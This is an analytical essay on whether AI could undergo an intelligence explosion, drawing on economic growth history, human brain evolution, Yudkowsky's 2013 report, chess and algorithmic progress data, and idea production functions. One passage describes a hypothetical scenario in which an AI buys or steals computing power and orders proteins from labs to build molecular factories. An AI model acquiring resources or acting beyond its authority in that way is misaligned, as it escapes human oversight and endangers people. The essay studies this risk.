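In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before modern times. The economist Michael Kremer had published an influential version of the steady-acceleration theory in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that the growth rate could just as well have risen once, around the industrial revolution, without any long acceleration beforehand.

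Small errors in population estimates can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which is close to the usual estimates, the population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth accelerated. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed.

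Comparing several datasets doesn't help much, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that DeLong took his long-run population estimates from Kremer, and that the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas for the years before 1500. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called Maddison's pre-1820 figures "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

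Christiano accepted much of this in a long comment on Garfinkel's post, but still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that it needs fewer parameters than three separate exponentials and fits the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data, much more closely. He also thought people took separate revolutions seriously mainly because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusted. Garfinkel considered Hanson's growth modes the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth before modern times had been messy and irregular.

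In another comment on the post, Roodman was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, but he pointed out that this needn't make the future any calmer. If Hanson's pattern repeated twice, the second new growth mode could arrive within days of the first, and the economy could then double in seconds.

Hanson claimed some archaeological support for his model, which implies that growth sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the sudden "creative explosion" that some archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he cited evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan resembled much later ones. These finds are evidence against a sudden explosion, but they don't favour Hanson's model over Roodman's single accelerating curve, which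 also predicts gradual change.

Even for recent centuries, the number of transitions depends on the formula used. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and equipment, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which suggests three smaller changes instead of one industrial revolution. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found that additive growth fits the data better than exponential growth. This finding concerns productivity, not total output, so it could be true alongside either account of world growth.

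Even if Hanson is right that there were three past speed-ups and that the next will come from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four. That gives only a 50 percent chance that it will fall within the range of the earlier three and produce a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. One of the three depends on a doubtful comparison between brain size and output. Without it, only two past speed-ups remain, and the chance of falling between them is a third.

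The growth record can't justify a forecast as precise as a doubling time of "weeks". But growth has sped up twice, by about 250-fold with farming, if the rough estimates for foragers are anywhere near right, and by about 60-fold with industry. This makes a third speedup hard to rule out. The record helps much less with Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over locality, because figures for world output add everyone's production together and don't show how it is divided among owners.

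## What does the evolution of the human brain suggest?

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gave human evolution as his first reason for expecting large returns on cognitive reinvestment. He used it as evidence of how hard it is to make a better brain. Economic growth figures can't show this, because people kept much the same brains while the economy grew.

By the report's rough figures, Homo erectus appeared 3.2 million years after Australopithecus, an ape that walked upright, and modern humans appeared 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, by random mutation and without foresight. Yudkowsky reasoned that if such a crude process could keep improving brains without slowing down, then researchers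 who used their growing intelligence to improve themselves ought to foom.

The two steps may not have been equally large. Yudkowsky replied that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats suited to speech seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate, but he admitted that this was hand-waving. He also argued that if progress had become steeply harder, other species should have nearly caught up, with chimpanzees reaching a simple form of language while human ancestors were slowly developing full grammar. Only one species builds rockets, whereas millions are poisonous and none of those is far ahead of the rest. This argument assumes that selection was also pushing chimpanzees towards language, an assumption Christiano later disputed.

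Another worry is that intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and that we see a success only because nobody exists on the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky drew on an analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock usually takes far longer than that, the few who succeed will tend to have spent about equal time on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spread across Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between Australopithecus and humans.

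### Why brains grew

A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he reasoned, so humans would have evolved much sooner if size had been enough. But he thought the growth in size was also evidence about the value of better algorithms.

The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system instead. If energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system, selection would favour smaller brains until the last unit of energy was equally useful in both. If a mutation then let the brain do the same mental work with 19 percent of the body's energy, and further thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying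 efficient bulbs.

Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. For brains to grow this way, extra tissue must have usefully improved thinking, and the improved thinking must have usefully increased fitness (success in leaving descendants).

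Larger brains can in turn make better algorithms more valuable. Yudkowsky compared this to an innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything a company does 1 percent better, which is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. He thought an AI's k might therefore rise from below one to above one through a large increase in computing power alone, though he saw no way to estimate how likely this was. He was more confident that intelligence doesn't always need exponentially more hardware, since the brain had grown only fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

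That human brains grew is more certain than that better algorithms drove the growth. Brains could also have grown because meat and cooking made energy easier to get, or because thinking became more useful. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentions the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that brains grew to handle larger social groups. Either change could have made larger brains advantageous without better algorithms.

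Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people today have unusually large heads without having endangered their mothers at birth. Yudkowsky inferred that selection for larger brains hasn't been strong very recently. He allowed that the benefits of thinking, or of adding brain tissue, may have levelled off. This is awkward for his argument, because the most recent part of the record is the closest guide to intelligence above the human level.

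### How fast a mutation can spread

Perhaps the later improvements were much harder, but selection for intelligence became strong enough to make up for it. Human ancestors probably relied on intelligence to compete more than most animals do. Yudkowsky used two standard results from population genetics to argue that this explanation has limits.

Suppose that carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the average. The mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population of N individuals, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is still rare. If it does spread, this takes about

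2·ln(N)/s generations.

For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, s is 0.03 and ln(N) is about 13.1. The mutation has only a 6 percent chance of spreading, and takes about 875 generations if it does. The table shows results for smaller advantages, assuming 20 years per generation.

| Advantage, s | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 17,500 |
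| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 175,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 1.75 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 17.5 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.03 percent would need almost all the time since Homo erectus appeared to spread. One with an advantage of 0.003 percent would need longer than the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Fitness also rises a hundredth as fast if the typical advantage falls tenfold, because a tenth as many new mutations spread and each adds a tenth as much.

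This rules out a history in which human brains kept evolving quickly while each improvement brought almost no advantage. Strong selection can't explain such a history, because selection acts on the advantage a mutation brings. Yudkowsky concluded that if selection for intelligence had been enormous, we should expect humans to be vastly smarter than chimpanzees.

But the formula is about fitness, and a small mental improvement can sometimes bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky's example was runaway sexual selection, in which everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. An AI working on a scientific problem doesn't get a similarly large gain from being slightly better, so he accepted that any sexual selection for intelligence weakens his argument.

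### A scaled-up primate brain

Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small changes to the wiring. The formula helps explain why they don't differ more, even if selection for intelligence was strong. Some mutations are useful only once another has become common, so they have to spread one after another. Humans and chimpanzees split only a few hundred thousand generations ago. At 875 generations per mutation, that left time for a few hundred in a row, which Yudkowsky thought too few to build a complex new organ.

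Hanson drew a different lesson from the same anatomy. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that there was probably no fundamental difference in architecture, and that humans had become somewhat better at a few things, such as watching others, matching their movements and controlling their own hands and voices. This fits his view that intelligence consists of many tools and that a single new design is unlikely to transform it.

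The resemblance also creates a problem for the brain-size inference, because if the algorithms hardly changed, they can't be the main reason that extra tissue became more valuable. But if a fourfold enlargement of much the same brain accounts for most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, then the returns on size were very large, a possibility that matters for modern AI. Gross anatomy can't settle this, because small changes in wiring could greatly change how a brain works.

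### Was it culture?

Hanson thought humans differed from other animals mainly in their ability to accumulate discoveries through culture. He said a person raised without culture wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a prominent supporter of this view. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, reports that trained chimpanzees often beat people at remembering the order of ten digits that flash briefly on a screen. They can also settle on the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster than people do. Collins wasn't sure this means chimpanzees have as much raw brainpower as humans, and two games are a narrow test. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Henrich cited the Polar Inuit, who gradually lost valuable tools and technology after they became cut off from other Inuit, although their brains were as large as before. Henrich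 and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can also make groups better at reasoning.

A modest change in the brain could have started this process. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes through nine people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through 19, and at 99 percent through 99. Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal*, a review of the biologist Kevin Laland's book, quotes his conclusion that slightly more accurate copying can make short-lived habits "virtually immortal". A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise gradually.

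If culture explains most of human success, the jump from chimpanzees to humans may not be repeatable. AIs can already learn from what people have written, so they wouldn't gain the same advantage from starting to accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously but doubted that culture could be separated from individual intelligence. He thought chimpanzees who could transfer skills from brain to brain still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years.

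He also argued that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head, whereas AIs could copy themselves and share what they know. He admitted that the first 1 percent of the ability to share knowledge might be worth more than the remaining 99 percent. But he thought the printing press had brought larger gains than speech or writing, which is hard to explain if nearly all the benefit came at the start. He concluded that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain, though he thought it very unlikely that such a young species had already made all the large one-time gains.

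Culture also weakens the genetic argument. Someone slightly better at learning from others can gain much of what the whole group knows, so a small improvement to the brain could greatly increase fitness. Like sexual selection, this would let mutations spread quickly even if improvements in thinking were getting smaller.

In the later *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that culture is a reason not to expect the same jump in AI. On this account, most of what earlier animals learned was lost when they died, and humans leapt ahead because culture preserved what they learned. AI developers can already pass on what a system has learned, so they don't have this problem to fix. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history behind this argument. Children today are much better than chimpanzees at absorbing knowledge from older generations,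 but this ability may have evolved after culture became important. Similarly, chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but nobody thinks they exist because their wild ancestors were unusually tame.

### What were chimpanzees selected for?

Christiano argued that humans pulled ahead suddenly because evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. Selection favours whatever helps individuals have more descendants now, even if other skills would be valuable many generations later. Teaching also benefits the group much more than the teacher. A simple change might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology long before selection would have favoured that change.

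Christiano expected AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly because the people who build AI try to make it useful from the start. This fit his general argument that mediocre versions come before great ones. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compared evolution to a physics student who needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student's skill at algebra would jump suddenly, without a similar jump in physics.

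In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that progress would look somewhat different if selection had aimed for general ability, but said this didn't mean it would be smooth. Evolution changed relatively few genes, and brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. So small changes to a mind can add many abilities at once, whatever the search process was selecting for.

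That is good evidence that such changes exist, but AI developers might still find them early, while the resulting systems are weak. Ngo thought developers could easily miss them. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after *Perceptrons*, a book critical of them, and Ngo doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

He also wasn't convinced that other animals lack advanced cultural skills mainly because evolution happened to miss them. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he gave that explanation a 45 percent chance. He gave 40 percent to such skills not being very useful without human-like general and social abilities, and 15 percent to their being too complex to evolve without those abilities. Language does seem hard for selection to start, because a speaker needs a listener and listeners need some reason to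 trust what they hear. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting with cooperation among relatives.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one in human evolution, while the commenter who gave the physics example sided with Christiano.

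Their disagreement is about how suddenly AI will improve, and Christiano's explanation is compatible with large returns. If a simple change could have made chimpanzees much better at technology, then a small improvement in the design of a mind can greatly increase its abilities. Developers would be more likely than evolution to make such an improvement in stages.

### From fitness to engineering

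Even if brains were fairly easy for evolution to improve, they might not be for engineers. Yudkowsky thought engineers should find it easier, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partly finished wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole design before building it. Evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years matters less because a 3 percent improvement takes 875 generations to spread.

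Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of Homo erectus and then needed another 90 years to reach the human level. Evolution took far longer to produce Homo erectus from scratch than to get from there to modern humans, and Homo erectus already had most of the human brain's structure.

He conceded that even if every stage were easier for engineers than for evolution, the relative difficulty of the stages could differ, though he saw no evidence that it did. Engineers might also match Homo erectus at most tasks using methods that don't extend to the rest of what humans do, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. This possibility weakens the comparison considerably, because AI developers aren't recreating ancestral brains in order.

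Fitness is also an indirect measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky noted that John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Fitness is an even less direct measure of the ability to design minds, which no human ancestor used to improve its own brain. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how hard it was for evolution to improve minds from the outside, up to the human level, but it contains no example of the feedback that k describes.

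The fossil record would be little help in predicting how fast a self-improving AI would improve, even if improvements stayed as hard for it to find as they were for evolution. If intelligence rose in proportion to the total effort evolution put into improving it, a would be 1 in the growth equation. Brain sizes did seem to grow at an increasing rate, which would suggest a higher value, but Yudkowsky himself thought stronger selection could explain this. Fossils also don't give a value for the constant c.

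## How did the 2013 report try to formalise the question?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* drew on about a dozen kinds of evidence, including human evolution, computer chess, Intel's research spending and the growing number of scientific papers. Yudkowsky wanted a model of the underlying causes that could account for all the cases at once, rather than an extension of the curve from one favourite case. MIRI released the 93-page report in April 2013 and described it in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* as explaining one of the open problems of its research programme. In the announcement post, *New report*, Yudkowsky said he hoped economists would take up the problem.

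Yudkowsky called the subject "microeconomics" because an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, can choose its investments. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour can beat one that grows 100-fold in a year, because an AI that keeps reinvesting the hourly return ends the year with about 6,300 times what it started with. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its code or rent more computers long before it built a chip factory.

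Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to find rare good solutions in many fields without using much computing power. But he didn't want the question to depend on this definition, because some definitions settle the answer in advance. One researcher had defined self-improvement as an increase in the length of the shortest program that could reproduce an isolated system. This definition makes it easy to prove that improvement can grow only with the logarithm of time, because the system's starting state and the number of steps since then are enough to describe its later state. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't need to improve in this sense to invent powerful technology.

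Leaving intelligence loosely defined is a problem because k has no definite value until someone chooses a unit. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, treats the choice of a quantity as the first part of any singularity hypothesis, followed by the claims that the quantity will grow faster and faster and that this growth will transform history.

### The arguments behind the three scenarios

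The case for a fizzle, where k is below one, is that the number of possible solutions to most interesting problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If so, w units of mental work might improve an AI by only log(w). When the AI adds this gain to its original work, the improvement becomes log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on.

With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first result is 4.605. Reinvesting it raises the total to 4.650, and reinvesting again raises it to 4.6506. The successive increases are 0.045, 0.0004 and 0.000004, so each is about a hundredth of the one before, and k is about 0.01. If w is a million, k is about one in a million.

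This formula is rather pessimistic, because the AI reinvests a single result and never does any more work. Suppose instead that its ability is the logarithm of all the work ever done on it, and that each day it adds an amount of work equal to its ability. Starting from 100 units of work, its ability doubles in a little over three years. The next doubling takes nearly 16,000 years, so this AI fizzles too, although it never stops improving.

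Yudkowsky's first draft used a different series, log(w) + log(log(w)) + …, and a reader of the announcement pointed out that it doesn't work. With w = 100, the fourth term is negative, so the fifth is undefined. The reader also wasn't sure what units Yudkowsky was using for mental work, and correcting the series didn't answer that.

In a world where AI fizzles, engineers can build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, but it accomplishes less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million copies achieve only slightly more than one. People remain cheaper to employ, and chip makers stop building new factories because faster chips are hardly more useful.

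Commenters on the announcement argued at length about whether an AI would face such hard searches. One suggested that designing proteins might be an example. Yudkowsky answered that evolution improves proteins by changing one unit at a time. A gene with 20,000 DNA bases has only 60,000 variants that differ by one base, out of about 10^12,041 possible sequences of that length. If useful changes are often among those 60,000, there is no need to search the rest. Another commenter objected that evolution can keep any protein that happens to help, whereas an AI might need one that does a particular job, which could be much harder to find.

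The case for combustion, where k is slightly above one, rests on the record of the world economy. The economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, yet it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. If a round of reinvestment takes a year and the economy grows by 3 percent, k is about 1.03. On this view, nothing important changes when some of the researchers are AIs. A single AI could also do little compared with seven billion people, so for some time the rest of the world would do more to improve AI than any AI did to improve itself. Yudkowsky replied with the Lucas critique, arguing that people produced this growth without being able to redesign their brains, so the trend may not hold for minds that can.

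The same fact supports the case for an explosion, as does the argument that evolution improved human ancestors' brains without needing ever more time. In the scenario, an AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, until it can predict the shapes of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster computers. Yudkowsky was very unsure how long the AI would take to become superintelligent, and thought it could take anywhere from seconds to years.

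Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length. He suggested that this might not reflect on its merits, since people who expect nothing interesting to happen don't write papers about it.

### More minds, or better ones?

An AI with a given amount of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranked these as

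quantity < (size, speed) < quality

without saying whether size or speed was worth more. The ranking was part of his quarrel with Hanson, whose em economy grows mainly by adding minds.

He put speed above quantity because many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available. A fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. A conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about 10^12 statements. An ordinary processor in 2013 could do a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day.

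Fast thinkers might still have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that thinking limits their research more than equipment does. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so doubling their thinking speed might not speed up their research.

On returns to size, Yudkowsky argued that ten small processors with slow connections can never do better than one processor with the same total power, and often do much worse. He guessed that science would gain nothing from having ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth as large, even though total brain volume would double. But he admitted he knew relatively little about these returns.

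Yudkowsky put quality first because no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. This argument assumes that better design explains most of the difference between the two species, but the anatomy of their brains doesn't settle whether it does. He also said that in fields where computers are visibly improving, new algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a new one.

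Yudkowsky's most colourful evidence about how much the number of brains matters was a chess game played over the internet in 1999. Garry Kasparov faced the World, a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and added a note that this weakened the evidence substantially.

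Yudkowsky also thought that science had gained remarkably little from adding scientists. The number of papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Perhaps problems had become harder, or each discovery had to wait for the one before it. In either case, an AI that copied itself onto more computers would face the same limits. He preferred to blame the way people organise science.

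Yudkowsky's explanation of why human groups do badly makes them a poor guide to the value of running more AIs, because AIs could copy skills to one another instead of spending years on teaching. This weakens the case for putting quantity last.

### What chess showed

Yudkowsky found in chess a rare numerical record of how a mental skill improves. Elo ratings are designed so that the same gap in rating always means the same chance of winning. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76 percent.

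Each doubling of computing power lets an unchanged chess program look further ahead by a roughly constant amount, which adds a roughly constant number of rating points. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites an estimate that a program must be six times faster to search one level deeper. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 points. At that rate, gaining 1,000 points takes five more levels and almost 8,000 times as much computing power. The gains were smaller above a rating of 2,000, about the level of the best programs in 1980.

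Computing power alone therefore gave the kind of returns that the fizzle predicts. But programmers were also improving the algorithms. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. By his figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a desktop computer doing 2.4 billion.

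The hardware half of this comparison seems to be wrong. The desktop chip's clock ran at 2.4 billion cycles a second, but it had four cores, each able to do several operations per cycle. Deep Blue also did much of its searching on special chess chips, which the figure of 11.8 billion leaves out. Grace has a cleaner comparison between Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, and a later version of Rybka that was about 200 points better on equivalent hardware.

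The returns on computing power also look better or worse depending on the scale. A gain of 200 points roughly triples a player's odds of winning, so in the 1970s experiments a sixfold increase in speed tripled the odds. Measured by odds, ability grew roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.64, much faster than a logarithm. Grace points out that progress which slows down on one measure always speeds up on some other. She suggests that anyone studying self-improvement should probably measure the results in the same units as the effort. Chess has no such measure, because being better at chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs.

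Unlike the record of a fixed chess program, Intel's showed exponentially growing spending on each generation of chips, but even faster exponential growth in the chips' power. Yudkowsky concluded that there is no single law of returns on mental work. Chess, chips and brains involve different investments, and a good model would have to predict a different curve for each.

### Three steps towards a forecast

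Yudkowsky proposed building such a model in three steps:

1. Take one person's position and write it as curves that relate investment to results, precisely enough that its predictions follow by calculation. State which past observations rule out which curves.
2. Combine several people's curves in a common model, with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations seem to count against them.
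3. Give every plausible combination of curves a starting probability, with simpler and more regular ones getting more. Update these probabilities using the historical record, then calculate the chance of each outcome.

Someone who claims that each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much hardware would have to explain why human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. They could answer that human brains are better designed, but then they would need a second curve for the returns on design, and an AI might improve along that curve without any extra hardware.

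Yudkowsky didn't carry out any of the steps. He thought the whole project would take at least a PhD thesis and perhaps a funded team. He expected it to produce only a few crude yes-or-no answers, and thought early attempts would most likely return "Dunno". He hoped to learn whether growth would be smooth or jerky and how steep it would be near the human level. He didn't expect a model to predict when AI would arrive, a question on which his median estimate and Carl Shulman's were 45 years apart.

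Yudkowsky was nevertheless confident that the answer would be foom, because he thought the historical evidence already ruled out most regular curves that don't lead to one. The three steps were meant to test this kind of conclusion, and nobody had yet written down the curves. He may have been right that the evidence excludes regular curves that neither stall nor explode, such as the growth equation with *a* between 0 and 1, but the report contains no calculation showing this. He admitted that if a model predicted no foom, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

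### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

Two philosophers described the same problem in other terms. One of them, Chalmers, proposed a proportionality thesis, in which each gain in intelligence leads to an equal gain, so k is exactly one. If the gains are equal percentages, they compound. At 10 percent per generation, an AI's successors would be a hundred times as intelligent as the original after 49 generations.

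Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for some kind of AI that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He thought denying it was perhaps the best way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion, since each gain might lead to a smaller one. He also conceded that if the thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

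Nick Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI does all the work itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the AI improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves instead, growth follows the equation with a = 2, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

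Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6* found his case for the faster kinds weak. Unused hardware or a store of unread text could make an AI easy to improve for a while, but the AI could use up each only once, and probably would have done so already. The case therefore depended on a huge increase in optimisation power, first from people joining a promising project and then from the AI itself. Applying Bostrom's ratio, which separates effort from difficulty, still requires measuring both.

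### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI, collected some of the measurements such a model would need. In a study published later in 2013, she looked at how quickly algorithms had improved in six fields.

| Field | Progress |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions |
| Chess and Go | Chess: 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Go: about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Hardware accounted for roughly half of each |
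| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades; hardware's share is unclear |
| Physics simulations | Roughly half of the gains came from hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | Some programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy rose more and more slowly, though some vision tasks had sped up |

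Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Most improvements were small, and progress looked fairly smooth from year to year, much as Hanson would have expected. Grace suggested that if algorithms typically take six months to five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But she noted that superhuman researchers would probably work faster than human ones.

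Her chess data also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that chess algorithms improved especially fast once programmers began to share their code. Grace found that programmers did credit open-source programs with helping them a great deal, but the ratings showed no general speed-up that sharing could explain. They rose steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 and barely rose after that.

Grace warned that fields with well-known improvements may not be typical. One reader, commenting on the post that announced her study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought she had chosen fields mainly because their data were easy to get. AI Impacts noted that nobody had updated her figures since 2013 and that machine learning had generally progressed faster by 2017. Epoch AI more recently guessed at a tenfold gain a year, which is much faster than anything in the table.

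The differences between the fields support a later criticism of Yudkowsky's report, that returns may vary between mental skills and between levels of ability. In satisfiability, Grace found a hint that returns vary with the level of ability. By one measure, programs became slower on almost all the randomly generated problems that had taken them less than a second, but much faster on those that had taken over 100 seconds. The pattern disappeared when she used another measure.

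If k changes with ability, a process can take off and then level off. Suppose k is 1.2 for the first ten rounds of reinvestment and 0.8 after that. A first gain of 10 units then leads to a total gain of about 570 units. Yudkowsky had allowed for this when he rejected a single law of returns and asked how steep growth would be near the human level. But each of his three scenarios gives k a single value or range.

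Grace's study couldn't supply a value for k at any level, because she measured mostly results, not the effort behind them. It is hard to find out how many hours people spend on a chess program, or how much they borrow from one another. A steady 50 points a year could mean that improvements stayed equally easy to find, or that they became much harder while more and more people looked for them.

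## How fast do the returns to research fall?

Economists who study innovation try to compare a field's progress with the effort behind it, which Grace mostly didn't measure.

### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the growth it produced across a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising steeply while growth per researcher was falling. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

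They found a similar pattern in the US economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed those figures in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so productivity rose about 2.5-fold in total and research effort nearly 30-fold.

This weakens the argument Yudkowsky based on technology growing exponentially while human brains stayed the same, because the number of researchers was rising all along. By these figures, progress would have slowed if the number of researchers hadn't grown. The record looks more like Hanson's em economy, where growth depends on the number of workers.

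The figures for the whole economy are less reliable than they look. Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men. Erdil and colleagues tried to separate the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but this measure and productivity rise so closely together that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. They couldn't even rule out that research effort has no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the evidence against it has to come from other sources.

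Deciding whose work to count is also hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they didn't know how to add up the effort.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the relationship between effort and progress with an idea production function. The usual version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

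dS/dt = c·S^(1−β)·L^λ

Here S is the level of a technology. For AI software, it can be how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computing power. The left side, dS/dt, is how fast S is improving. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a research team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage falls as the technology gets better.

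Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, c·L^λ/S^β. Every doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β, and every doubling of L multiplies it by 2^λ. To keep growth steady, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time the technology doubles. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, effort must rise 1.4-fold for each doubling, and if r is 0.5, it must rise fourfold.

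Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to S, and after adjusting the constant the equation becomes

dS/dt = c·S^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation for a self-improving AI, with a = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ > β, that is, if r > 1.

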